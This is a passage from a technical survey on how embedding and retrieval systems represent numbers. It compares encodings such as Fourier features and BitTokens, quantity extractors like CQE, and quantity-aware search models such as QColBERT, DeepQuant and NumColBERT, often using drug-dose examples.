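$$F(x) = \bigl[\cos(2\pi x/T),\ \sin(2\pi x/T)\bigr]_{T = 10,\,100,\,1000,\,\dots}$$

with shorter periods for decimal places. Each pair acts as a dial, like the waves inside large language models:

| Number | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
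| 5 | 180° | 18° | 1.8° |
| 6 | 216° | 21.6° | 2.16° |
| 50 | 0° | 180° | 18° |

The dials determine every digit, and every number's vector has the same length, so normalisation loses no information. They also make addition easy, because the angles add. For 5 + 6, the first dial reaches 180° + 216° = 396°, which is the same as 36°, the angle for 1, the last digit of 11. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no comparable shortcut. A network has to convert the angles back into digits, multiply those and convert the result into angles.

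The dials repeat, which causes the same problem for similarity as a language model's own waves. The cosine between two numbers is the average of the cosines on the separate dials:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{T}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(x-y)}{T}\right)$$

With the three dials above, closer numbers don't always get more similar vectors. The vector for 5 has a cosine of 0.94 with the vector for 6 and −0.33 with the one for 50, but it also has a cosine of 0.94 with the one for 15 and only 0.32 with the one for 10.

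Covering a wider range of numbers makes the vectors for whole numbers more similar. Kreitner and colleagues tested FoNE with 17 periods for whole numbers and 32 for decimals. All whole numbers have the same components for the 32 decimal periods, and small whole numbers have nearly the same components for most of the other 17. If those 17 periods start at 10, the cosine similarity between the vectors for 5 and 50 rises from −0.33 to 0.92.

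A network also may not be able to use the waves in its number vectors. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of several kinds of network, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The paper proves that random variation between vectors can make it impossible for a linear classifier to separate numbers by their last digit, even if the wave stays equally strong. FoNE's vectors have no such variation at the input, but the formula doesn't control what later layers do to them.

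### BitTokens: the computer's own format

Kreitner and colleagues developed BitTokens to make multiplication easier as well. Their encoding copies the 64 bits computers use to store a decimal number. One bit gives the sign, 11 give a power of two and 52 give the remaining digits in binary. For example, 5 is stored as 1.25 × 2², 6 as 1.5 × 2² and 50 as 1.5625 × 2⁵. The encoding turns each bit into a coordinate of −1 or 1. It also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal to help with division.

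In tests with small language models trained from scratch, BitTokens gave nearly perfect results on comparison, addition, multiplication and division. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, as the proof suggested, and xVal did poorly on every task. One exception to BitTokens' lead was averaging several numbers, where models that read and wrote numbers digit by digit did better. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra steps these models get as they write out the answer. BitTokens did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

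BitTokens cover numbers from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸ with at least 15 significant digits, so they avoid both DICE's fixed range and xVal's lack of precision. Their weakness is that numbers close in value can have very different encodings. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a model that should output 7 (0111 in binary). If it outputs 8 (1000), all four bits are wrong, but if it outputs 3 (0011), only one is.

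The same thing affects cosine similarity. Without the bits of 1/x, the patterns for 5 and 6 differ in two of 64 places, giving a cosine of 0.94, and those for 5 and 50 differ in five, giving 0.84. But 5 and 20 differ in only one place, giving 0.97, so 20 mg would count as closer to 5 mg than 6 mg would. Including the bits of 1/x doesn't change that order.

### Keeping the digits and adding the value

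Most of these encodings replace the number's ordinary tokens, so they lose whatever the model has learned about particular numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) keeps those tokens and puts an extra one in front. In "they have 14 apples", the model reads a special number token, then 1 and 4. A small network computes the special token's vector from the digits, the sign and the number of digits before and after the decimal point. Because this network is trained, the positions of the vectors for 5, 6 and 50 cannot be predicted in advance.

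Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats, with numbers of up to seven digits, gave exactly right answers 68.7% of the time with digits alone and 72.4% with the extra token. Division improved most, from 46% to 65%. Multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, but another method, which makes the model state how many digits a number has before writing it, reached 54.5%. The extra token lowered accuracy on remainders after division from 7.6% to 5.1%.

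The method doubles the compute needed for training, because a model that generates numbers has to predict the special vector before it has the value. An embedding model only encodes existing text, so it could presumably use the extra token without the added compute.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tried something similar with pretrained models. They added vectors inspired by FoNE to the ordinary token vectors and trained the models on addition. The table shows the share of exactly right sums for numbers of the lengths in training and for longer ones:

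| Model, longest numbers in training | Added vectors | Lengths in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | No | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Yes | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | No | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Yes | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |

The added vectors helped a good deal just beyond the training lengths and much less after that. Barman and colleagues also probed the Llama model just before it answered. The probe could read the last digit of the sum 13% of the time without the added vectors and 85% of the time with them, yet the model still failed on longer numbers. They note that the failure could lie partly in how the model represents long numbers. Doses rarely have 15 digits, so the length limit hardly matters for prescriptions, but the probe result is another case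 of a network containing a number without using it reliably.

### From the number's vector to the sentence's

The experiments on these eight encodings tested number vectors alone, or networks trained to calculate, label or predict. None measured the similarity of whole sentences. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses a Fourier code outside arithmetic, to encode the prices of products that a shopper has clicked on. But there too, a language model trained for the task processes the prices, which is far more flexible than comparing two finished vectors by their cosine.

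In the earlier example of 12 token vectors at right angles, replacing one number with another gives averages with a cosine of (11 + ρ)/12, where ρ is the cosine between the two number vectors:

| Encoding | 5 and 6 | 5 and 50 | Averages of 12 tokens, 5 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, two dimensions, 0 to 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| DICE, two dimensions, 0 to 100 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.930 |
| Prototypes at 1, 10 and 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.967 |
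| Mantissa and exponent, equal weight | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.958 |
| xVal, scaled to equal length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Fourier, three periods | 0.94 | −0.33 | 0.889 |
| BitTokens, without 1/x | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.987 |

Even if an encoding gave 5 and 50 opposite vectors, the averages would still have a cosine of 0.83. Two unrelated vectors would give 0.92, and several of the encodings give a higher cosine than that. An encoding that keeps numbers close together to preserve their order can therefore make the sentences harder to tell apart than arbitrary vectors would.

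xVal behaves very differently when token vectors have unequal lengths. If the other 11 tokens have length 1 and the number's vector is 5u or 50u, two texts that differ only in that number have a cosine of 0.87. But two texts with no words in common that both contain 50 have a cosine of 0.996, because the number's vector dominates both averages. This is an extreme form of the granularity dilemma.

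These calculations apply to vectors at the model's input, which a transformer can change greatly before pooling. It could learn to magnify a small difference between DICE vectors or to combine Fourier components into a smooth scale. But standard contrastive training would do little to teach it either, even if the input represents the value well.

Indirect evidence from existing models suggests that a precise vector at the input is not enough. Several large language models already have something like a Fourier code in their input vectors for numbers, yet the embedding models built on large language models that Deng and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on ordinary integers. The comparison is imperfect because Kadlčík and colleagues found that code in other models, and some of the embedding models come from the Qwen family, which splits numbers into single digits.

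Using a number encoding also requires identifying which numbers are quantities. Encoding the 1 and 2 in "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" by value would make two different diseases look like close measurements. Thawani and colleagues avoided this by using Wikipedia sentences in which editors had marked the measurements, but prescriptions and clinical notes seldom have such marks. Keeping the ordinary tokens, as Dutulescu and colleagues do, limits the harm from encoding numbers that aren't quantities. Units are a separate problem, since 5 mg and 0.005 g are the same dose but have different values, and none of these formulas converts units.

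A proper test of the repair would train four versions of one embedding model, with and without a number encoding, and with and without examples in which only a number is wrong. Deng and colleagues' questions could measure sensitivity to numbers, and a standard search test could measure any loss elsewhere. If the encoding helped only when combined with the new examples, the main obstacle would be the training. The encoding would be unnecessary if the examples helped just as much without it.

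## Extracting quantities and comparing them outside the vector

A search system can extract numbers from the text instead of relying on the embedding to represent them. For example, a program can find "50 mg" in a prescription, store the value 50 and the unit milligram, and compare them with the query arithmetically. The embedding then only has to match the drug and the subject. This lets the system distinguish 5 from 50 reliably once they are extracted correctly, but the program may still miss a number, misread its unit or attach it to the wrong thing.

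### Q-REAS: deciding by rules

Ravichander and colleagues built an early system of this kind, Q-REAS, as a baseline for their EQUATE entailment tests. It turns every quantity in the premise and the hypothesis into a record with eight fields. Two fields hold the value and the unit, and the other six hold context, such as the thing measured, the verb, the location and whether the quantity is rising or falling.

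The value is always a range. "100 men" becomes [100, 100] and "fewer than 700 men" becomes [−∞, 700]. The first range lies inside the second, so a company that employs 100 men employs fewer than 700. Words like "about" widen the range by 2% on each side, so "about 50 mg" becomes [49, 51]. All ranges include their endpoints, so Q-REAS would also count exactly 700 men as fewer than 700.

Q-REAS then looks for quantities in the premise that it can compare with each quantity in the hypothesis. Their units must be the same word, related words according to a dictionary, or a job or nationality paired with a word for people. This rule prevents it from comparing "7 US soldiers" with "10 Iraqis". If no single quantity matches, it tries short equations. For example, "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" supports "I have two apples" because 3 − 1 = 2.

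Q-REAS labels a pair "entailment" if the premise supports every quantity in the hypothesis, and "neutral" if a quantity has nothing to compare with. Its published rules give "contradiction" only when the values match but the units conflict, so a simple mismatch such as 5 mg and 50 mg is labeled neutral. Because the Stress Test has three equally common labels, this may have limited Q-REAS's accuracy there to two-thirds; it scored 63.3%.

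On AwpNLI, the set that requires arithmetic, Q-REAS scored 71.5%. Its average was 24.2 percentage points higher than that of GPT, the best neural model overall, on the two synthetic sets, but 8.1 points lower on the three sets from real sources. Unlike GPT, Q-REAS did better on news sentences that Ravichander and colleagues had made false by changing numbers, scoring 98.1% on the changed pairs and 75.4% on the originals. Rules are good at rejecting wrong numbers but often fail to recognise a correct one when the wording around it differs.

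### CQE: from a sentence to a record

Search needs the extraction step of Q-REAS but not the entailment judgment. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) describes an extractor that works on one sentence at a time. The extractor first cleans up punctuation, changing "m.p.h" to "mph", and discards dates and phone numbers. It then splits the sentence into words, keeping units such as "km/h" whole.

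Next, a parser works out the grammar of the sentence, and 61 handwritten rules use that parse to find values, units and words such as "about", "more than" or "fell". One rule finds a number that depends grammatically on a noun and treats the noun as the unit. CQE can also fill in a missing unit from a similar clause nearby. It drops numbers that belong to names, such as the 500 in "S&P 500".

The last steps identify what each quantity describes, which CQE calls the concept, and convert values and units to a standard form. A dictionary of 531 units maps "EUR" and "euros" to the same entry. For 18 ambiguous forms, such as "pound", a small BERT classifier chooses the meaning from the context. From "German DAX fell 0.4 pc, while the CAC40 in France gained 0.1", CQE produces these records:

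| Value | Unit | Change | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | percentage | down | German, DAX |
| 0.1 | percentage | up | CAC40, France |

CQE doesn't convert between units. It recognises "mg" and "milligrams" as the same unit, but treats 5 mg and 0.005 g as different quantities unless another program converts them to the same unit.

The developers tested CQE on 590 news sentences containing 904 quantities. Its F1 score was 92.0 for values alone and 85.6 when the unit also had to be right. Quantulum3, the best of the older extractors, scored 73.0 and 47.2. The gaps are partly due to the test covering the features that CQE supports. For example, the test counts "200 people" as a quantity with the unit "people", while Quantulum3 ignores such units.

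An F1 of 85.6 still leaves many errors for a search engine. CQE found the right value and unit for 85.5% of the quantities, so it missed or misread about one in seven. For a search to match quantities reliably, they must be extracted correctly from both the query and the document. If errors occurred independently and at this same rate in each, both would be right about 73% of the time.

Most of CQE's errors came from parsing the grammar incorrectly. It also had trouble with very short sentences such as "rmb 10 usd 20", and with telling whether "year" meant a duration or an age. Concepts were the hardest part to extract, with CQE scoring 76.1 when any overlap with the correct words counted and 57.0 when the words had to match exactly.

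GPT-3 scored 59.1 on values with units after seeing ten examples, but that comparison is out of date. In *LitXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached an F1 of 0.97 at extracting the composition of materials from scientific papers. This task is different but not obviously easier. Much smaller models also do well now. *Automated Extraction of Techno-Economic Data from 76,000 Energy System Studies* (2026) uses Quinex, an extractor based on models with 124 and 783 million parameters. Its F1 for finding quantities is over 98%, so that step is close to solved for such text, but it is less accurate at linking them to the right property (87%) and the right entity (82%).

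### Scoring "over 20 mg"

In *Numbers Matter!*, Almasian and colleagues used CQE to add quantities to three existing search systems. They ran CQE on every sentence in a collection and built a quantity index, which lists the sentences that contain each value-unit pair. An ordinary text index covers the words. CQE also separates a query's quantity and condition from its search terms, and the system scores the two parts independently.

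For a query value x and a document value v in the same unit, the quantity score depends on the condition:

$$\Phi_{=} = e^{-|x-v|}, \qquad \Phi_{>} = \begin{cases} x/v & v > x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \Phi_{<} = \begin{cases} v/x & v < x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the query "over 20 mg", this gives:

| Dose in the document | 10 mg | 20 mg | 21 mg | 25 mg | 40 mg | 400 mg |
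|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The preprint by Almasian and colleagues and the final version both print the two inequalities the wrong way round. As printed, they would give 25 mg a score of 0 and 10 mg a score of 2, although the text says that scores lie between 0 and 1. Almasian's doctoral thesis, *Quantity-centric Search and Retrieval*, prints them correctly.

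The score jumps at the threshold, which is hard to achieve with a single cosine, but then falls as values get further above it. A dose of 400 mg satisfies "over 20 mg" just as 25 mg does, yet it scores only 0.05 more than a dose that doesn't. Almasian and colleagues chose to rank values near the threshold first, as someone shopping for a slightly larger screen might want. The thesis also gives formulas that reverse the order, and suggests letting the user choose.

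The ratio has a problem at zero too. For "over 0%", every positive value scores 0, the same as a negative one.

The equality formula compares quantities by their difference, so the score depends on the unit. In a search for 0.05 mg, a tenfold overdose of 0.5 mg scores 0.64. The same two doses written as 50 and 500 micrograms score almost 0. Converting small doses to micrograms before scoring would fix this example, and a formula based on the ratio would fix the problem for any unit.

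A sentence may contain several quantities, so the system adds up the scores and divides by the number of quantities n:

$$\text{qs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [u_i = u_x]\;\Phi(x, v_i)$$

The bracket is 1 if the units match and 0 otherwise. This keeps a fridge 88 cm high from matching a search for 88 litres. But dividing by the number of quantities dilutes a match, much as pooling does. "Take 25 mg" scores 0.8, while "Take 25 mg twice daily for 3 weeks" scores 0.27 if the extractor finds three quantities in it. Taking the highest score instead of the average would avoid this.

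### Adding the score to text search

The system divides each sentence's text score by the highest text score for that query, so that the best match gets 1, and then adds the quantity score with equal weight. Suppose three prescriptions come up in a search for a drug at doses over 20 mg:

| Dose | Text score | Quantity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 10 mg | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
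| 400 mg | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The quantity score moves the 40 mg prescription to the top, but the 10 mg one still ranks above the 400 mg one because its wording is closer to the query. A document with the wrong dose gets no bonus but stays in the results. For a hard requirement, such as a safety limit, filtering out documents that don't meet it would be safer, provided the extraction is reliable.

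Almasian and colleagues added the quantity score to BM25, ColBERT and SPLADE to make QBM25, QColBERT and QSPLADE. SPLADE is a neural model that adds related words to a text and weights them, so that a keyword index can search by meaning. QBM25 adds the score only to sentences that contain the search terms, so a sentence about the wrong company doesn't rank higher just because its price matches.

QColBERT adds the quantity score only to the candidates that ColBERT has already found. This raises the average search time only slightly, from 36 to 42 milliseconds, but it can't recover a sentence that ColBERT left out. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 prescriptions for one drug, a quantity index could find all 20 prescriptions for 5 mg, while QColBERT would rescore only those among ColBERT's candidates.

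### FinQuant and MedQuant

To test these systems, Almasian and colleagues made two sets of queries by hand. FinQuant has 420 queries over 306,291 sentences from news articles, and MedQuant has 210 queries over 153,252 sentences from medical documents. In each set, a third of the queries are for quantities equal to a given value, a third for quantities above it and a third for quantities below it. Most queries use words that appear in the collection, but 120 in FinQuant and 90 in MedQuant use a synonym or a broader term, such as "social media channel" instead of "YouTube channel".

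The table gives nDCG@10. The fine-tuned models are versions of SPLADE and ColBERT that the researchers trained further on generated examples, without a quantity index:

| System | FinQuant | MedQuant |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BM25 with a numerical filter | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Cohere v3, a commercial embedding model | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| SPLADE | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ColBERT | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SPLADE, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.29 |
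| ColBERT, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| QBM25 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| QSPLADE | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| QColBERT | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Almasian and colleagues call the systems with a quantity index "disjoint" and the fine-tuned ones "joint". The preprint's results table swaps these labels, and the final version corrects them.

On FinQuant, the quantity score doubled ColBERT's nDCG@10 without any training. It raised MRR@10 from 0.35 to 0.69, and the share of relevant sentences found in the first 100 results from 70% to 87%. QBM25, which has no neural network for the text, nearly matched the fine-tuned ColBERT overall, though it did much worse on the queries with synonyms. QColBERT handled those well, so it could still search by meaning after the quantity score was added.

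QColBERT's advantage over fine-tuning nearly disappears on MedQuant, where it scored 0.37 and the fine-tuned ColBERT scored 0.36. Almasian and colleagues warn that CQE's output was noisy on medical text, which lowered the quality of the test. CQE's rules came from patterns in financial and scientific documents. A hospital searching its own notes would probably need an extractor built for clinical language to see gains like those on FinQuant.

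Even the FinQuant result probably overstates how well the systems that use CQE perform. Annotators chose the relevant sentences from candidate lists that CQE had helped to build, already filtered by value and condition. If CQE missed the number in a sentence, that sentence was unlikely to make the list. When a sentence was left off, QColBERT wasn't penalized for missing it, and plain ColBERT got no credit for finding it. Almasian and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may be incomplete and that the test can't measure the effect of extraction errors. In a fairer test, people would look for relevant sentences without CQE's help.

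All the systems did worse on conditions such as "over" and "under" than on exact values, by almost 0.20 on FinQuant. The thesis suggests that these conditions require an understanding of scale. That can't fully explain the drop for QColBERT, whose formulas compare the numbers exactly. Accidental matches may be part of the reason, because a number that describes something else will rarely equal the query's value but can easily lie above or below it.

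### Training on the extractor's output

The fine-tuned models also depended on CQE for their training examples. For every pair of concept and unit in the collection, a template produced queries such as "Disney+ price under $7.99 a month". Real sentences about that concept served as matches if their value met the condition and as negatives if it didn't. FinQuant's collection supplied 40,732 such pairs and MedQuant's 20,376.

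The researchers then tried three ways of adding variety:

- GPT-3 replaced the concept with a synonym or broader term, so that "Disney+" became "streaming platform".
- They swapped the unit for another spelling of the same unit, which kept the sentence a match, or for a related unit, which made it a negative.
- They changed the value so that a match no longer met the condition, or so that a negative did.

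The third method, which changes values, produces examples in which only the number separates a match from a negative, yet it helped least. Each method improved the original model when used alone, but adding the third to the other two made the results slightly worse, so the final models use only the first two. The thesis reports that neither adding more examples with changed values nor writing numbers in scientific notation helped.

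This suggests that a few edited numbers may not be enough to fix an embedding model, but it isn't strong evidence that such examples are useless. The final models were still trained on real sentences with the right subject and unit but the wrong value. They also learned to use the numbers to some extent, since hiding the values or units in the documents reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy more than the original models'.

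The training carried over fairly well to new subjects. A ColBERT trained on medical examples scored 0.06 lower on FinQuant than one trained on financial examples, but still well above the original ColBERT.

Better search results don't guarantee a better answer when a language model summarizes them. In the thesis, GPT-3.5 answered 42 questions with numerical conditions, using the top ten passages that each system found. Almasian rated how well the answers agreed with the facts on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.67 with ColBERT, 0.71 with QColBERT and 0.60 with the fine-tuned ColBERT. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. When asked for leases above $550 per square metre, GPT-3.5 listed four, but three didn't qualify. Newer models are much better at detecting wrong numbers, so the summarizing step is probably less of a problem now.

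### The right number on the wrong product

The quantity index stores only values and units, not what each number describes. Almasian and colleagues give the example of a search for "iPhone XR below €200". In one sentence, the iPhone XR costs €236.50 and a Samsung phone costs €132. The iPhone's price fails the condition, but the Samsung's price scores 132/200 = 0.66. Dividing by the number of quantities in the sentence, two, gives a bonus of 0.33. The sentence also gets a high text score because it names the right phone.

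The same mistake can happen with prescriptions, since one line of a note often lists several drugs. In a search for warfarin over 20 mg, "warfarin 5 mg and metoprolol 25 mg" would get a bonus of 0.4 because of the metoprolol dose.

Storing the concept with each value would help, and CQE already extracts it. The thesis rejects this option because concepts consist of several words, which would make the index much larger, and because a search for "phone" would miss a concept stored as "iPhone XR". Extraction errors would also remove relevant sentences from the results. This is a real risk with an F1 of 57.0 for exact concepts, although an extractor as accurate as Quinex would weaken the objection. As a compromise, the concept could be used only to adjust the score, so that an extraction error lowers a sentence's rank without removing it.

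A query can also contain a number that isn't a condition. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Quantity Search* project gives the example of athletes who ran 200 m in under 20 seconds. The 200 m identifies the race and the 20 seconds is the limit, so a program has to work out each number's role before comparing anything.

Some errors occur because the index keeps only the number, even though CQE records whether a document says "more than" or "less than". The index therefore stores "less than 5 mg" as 5 mg, and a search for "over 4 mg" gives it a score of 0.8. If the extractor misses a quantity, the sentence gets no quantity score and is ranked by its text score alone. Fujimaki and Kato also object that a separate extractor and index make a search system more complex and more expensive to run. They give this as one reason for NumColBERT, which keeps the numbers in the model's vectors.

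### Storing a range such as "18 to 65 years"

Neither FinQuant nor MedQuant has queries for a range, such as "between 500 and 800 dollars", or for a negation, such as "not 500 dollars". The thesis does propose several formulas for a range in the query, but doesn't test them against the other systems. The table applies three of them to a search for patients aged 18 to 65:

| Patient's age | Closest to the middle of the range | All ages in the range equal | Closest to the lower limit |
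|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 42 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first formula falls so steeply that a 30-year-old scores almost zero, so it suits only very narrow ranges. The second is right for finding eligible patients, except that all the formulas exclude the limits, and "18 to 65" normally includes people who are exactly 18 or 65. Replacing "less than" with "at most" in the formula would fix this.

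Matching a patient to a trial reverses the problem, because the range is now in the document and the single value in the query. CQE can extract "18 to 65 years" as the pair (18, 65), but the scoring formulas expect one value from the document. A simple solution is to store two numbers for every quantity, together with a note of whether each limit counts:

| Text | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
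| 18 to 65 years | 18, included | 65, included |
| at least 18 years | 18, included | none |
| over 18 years | 18, excluded | none |
| 40 years old | 40, included | 40, included |

CQE would need a small extension to fill in this table, because it has a category for "more than" but none for "at least". Once the limits are in place, a few comparisons answer most questions about a trial that accepts ages 18 to 65:

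| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept a patient aged 65? | 18 ≤ 65 and 65 ≤ 65 | Yes |
| Does it accept everyone aged 60 to 80? | 18 ≤ 60 and 80 ≤ 65 | No |
| Does it accept anyone aged 60 to 80? | 18 ≤ 80 and 60 ≤ 65 | Yes |

The second and third questions use the same two ranges but have different answers, so the system also has to determine whether the user wants one range to contain the other or only overlap with it. "Trials for people aged 60 to 80" could mean either.

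A trial for children may give ages in months, and "24 months" matches "2 years" only after conversion. CQE can also confuse ages with durations. If it records "18 to 65 years" as a duration, a search for an age won't find the trial, but a search for a treatment lasting 20 years might.

Negation is harder to extract than to calculate. If a trial excludes people aged 18 to 65, it accepts those below 18 or above 65, so the program only has to reverse the range test. But a sentence that excludes this age range contains the same numbers and unit as one that includes it, and CQE's records have no field for whether the range is included or excluded.

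## Training search models to respond to quantities

A quantity index compares numbers exactly but stores them without their context, so a search for an iPhone under €200 can match the price of a Samsung phone mentioned in the same sentence as an iPhone. DeepQuant (Agrawal and colleagues) and NumColBERT (Fujimaki and Kato, May 2026) keep the numbers inside the search model and train it to respond to them. DeepQuant still runs an extractor on every query and document, while NumColBERT needs none at search time. Both systems build on ColBERT, so they keep one vector per token.

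### Following a query through DeepQuant

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their system with the query "laptop storage over 256 GB". The extractor CQE finds the value and the unit, and DeepQuant rewrites 256 as 2.56 × 10². A special number token then replaces "256", so BERT's tokenizer can't split the number.

The vector for this token is the sum of a learned vector that all numbers share and a vector that encodes the value. About 10% of the value vector's coordinates come from a learned vector for the exponent, 2, and a formula like NumGPT's computes the rest from the mantissa, 2.56. BERT then processes the whole query, so the output vector at the number token can also reflect "storage", "over" and "GB".

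Several small networks take this output vector. Three predict the mantissa, the exponent and the unit, and are trained to match CQE's output. This training pushes BERT to preserve the quantity through all its layers. Another network estimates the probability that the user wants a smaller, equal or larger value. That is easy when the query contains "over", but a query like "phone with 10 hour battery" doesn't state the comparison. The training data has no labels for the comparison, so the network has to learn it from which documents are relevant.

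To score a number b in a document against the number a in the query, DeepQuant computes

$$r(b \mid a) = m(a,b) \sum_{o \,\in\, \{<,\,=,\,>\}} P(o \mid a)\, N_o(a,b)$$

Here m measures how well the units match, P(o | a) is the probability that the user means comparison o, and $N_o$ is a trained network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether b satisfies that comparison. The formula sums over all three comparisons, so DeepQuant never has to select just one.

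Suppose the probabilities for the laptop query are 0.8 for "over", 0.15 for "equal" and 0.05 for "under", and the comparison networks are always right. The table scores two laptops, with made-up values for the unit match:

| Laptop | Quantity | Unit match | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPad | 512 GB | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ThinkPad | 560 dollars | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| MacBook | 128 GB | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
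| MacBook | 1,200 dollars | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

DeepQuant keeps the best score in each document, so the ThinkPad gets 0.76 and the MacBook 0.05. Without the unit match, the MacBook's price would have counted as "over 256". The final score combines this quantity score with an ordinary ColBERT score for the other words:

$$S = (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{quantity}} + \alpha\, S_{\text{text}}$$

A small network sets α separately for each query. QColBERT, by contrast, gives the two scores the same weight every time.

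A weakness of DeepQuant's unit match is that the matches within each document must add up to 1. If a document contains only one quantity, its unit match is always 1, even if the unit is wrong. A laptop listing that gives a price of 560 dollars and no storage size would score 0.80 in the example above, more than the ThinkPad. In a listing with 512 GB of storage and 300 GB of cloud space, each quantity would get a unit match of 0.5, and the listing's best score would fall to 0.40.

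The comparison networks could correct for a wrong unit, because the vectors they compare also contain information about units. But Agrawal and colleagues also train the networks to compare every pair of numbers in a query and document regardless of unit, including 128 GB with 300 dollars, which works against this correction. They do this because prices and sizes in the training texts cluster around a few common values, while users may search for less common ones, as in "apartment under $337k".

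### How well DeepQuant works

DeepQuant scored an nDCG@10 of 0.59 on FinQuant and 0.44 on MedQuant, the financial and medical tests described earlier, compared with 0.56 and 0.37 for QColBERT. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.36 and 0.26, but it was at a disadvantage because it rated documents one at a time from 1 to 5, so many of the thousands of candidates must have tied. Newer language models would probably do better.

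Agrawal and colleagues then removed parts of the training and measured MRR@10 on FinQuant:

| Part removed | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Rule that keeps the three comparisons consistent | 0.723 |
| Extra practice at comparing numbers | 0.63 |
| Prediction of the mantissa and exponent | 0.59 |
| Prediction of the unit | 0.54 |

It isn't clear whether each part was removed alone or the removals accumulated. If each was removed alone, predicting the unit matters most and improves the score by 0.19. If the removals accumulated, predicting the unit improves it by 0.05, and the extra training matters most, at about 0.09.

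DeepQuant did worse than QColBERT on one kind of query in FinQuant, those for an exact value, with an MRR@10 of 0.732 against 0.801. Agrawal and colleagues blame the labels, which mark an iPhone at $499 as wrong for the query "iPhone $500". After they relaxed the labels by hand, the scores were 0.812 and 0.813, respectively. The right labels depend on the user. A shopper would be happy with $499, but someone checking prescriptions may need an exact match.

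Approximate matching helped on a private collection of product searches, where a product close to the requested value counts as relevant. DeepQuant scored an nDCG@10 of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for ColBERT and 0.25 for QColBERT. The exact arithmetic of a quantity index didn't help when users meant their numbers approximately.

DeepQuant should also be better at linking a number to the right product, because each number's vector reflects the words around it, but the published examples don't show this clearly. For the query "iPhone 11 Pro Max below $1100", Agrawal and colleagues count it as a success that DeepQuant focuses on the iPhone's price in a sentence about four phones and ranks the sentence as relevant, even though that price is $1,149. For "Samsung Galaxy Z less than $1000", the sentence labelled relevant gives prices for a Galaxy S10+ and a Galaxy Note 10+ but not for a Galaxy Z.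 A system can evidently get credit on this test for finding a price that meets the condition but belongs to a different phone.

### Several conditions at once

A shopper may want a smartphone under $500 with 512 GB of storage. DeepQuant assigns a comparison to each number in the query, so it can score each condition and add the scores. The FinQuant and MedQuant benchmarks have no queries with more than one condition, and such queries are rare in practice. Agrawal and colleagues found only 520 among 43,000 shopping queries.

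They therefore made their own test from a database of foods and their nutritional values, with 50,000 training pairs and 10,000 test queries. DeepQuant raised ColBERT's nDCG@10 from 0.388 to 0.419 on queries with two conditions, and from 0.322 to 0.360 on queries with three. These gains are much smaller than DeepQuant's 0.15 lead over a fine-tuned ColBERT on FinQuant. One possible reason is that entries such as "energy: 2243, nutrition-score: 14" have no units, so only the surrounding words indicate which numbers to compare.

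Adding the scores also lets a food rank highly even if it fails one condition. Agrawal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a phone at $550 may still interest someone who asked for one under $500. But if a trial requires patients to be over 18 and to take less than 20 mg, the search should exclude anyone who fails either condition, and adding the scores can't guarantee that.

DeepQuant doesn't convert units. Its developers also describe the extractor, CQE, as a single point of failure. If CQE misses a number in a document, DeepQuant can't compare that number with the query.

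### NumColBERT: a larger term for the number

Fujimaki and Kato set out to improve ColBERT without changing how it stores documents or calculates scores. NumColBERT's only new components at search time are two small networks that process the query. One estimates whether each token is part of a quantity. If the probability is above 0.5, the other multiplies the token's vector by a factor called a gate:

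$$\tilde{q}_i = g_i\, q_i, \qquad 0 < g_i < n$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the query. A gate above 1 enlarges the number's term in the MaxSim sum. A gate below 1 shrinks it, which is useful when the number is part of a product's name.

In the earlier SSD search example, the right document gained 0.2 on the number but lost 0.25 on the other words. A gate of 2 raises the gain to 0.4, so the right document ranks first. But the gate multiplies every match for that token by the same positive factor, so it can't change which document matches the number better. If "256" scores higher than "1,000" for "over 500", a larger gate makes the mistake worse.

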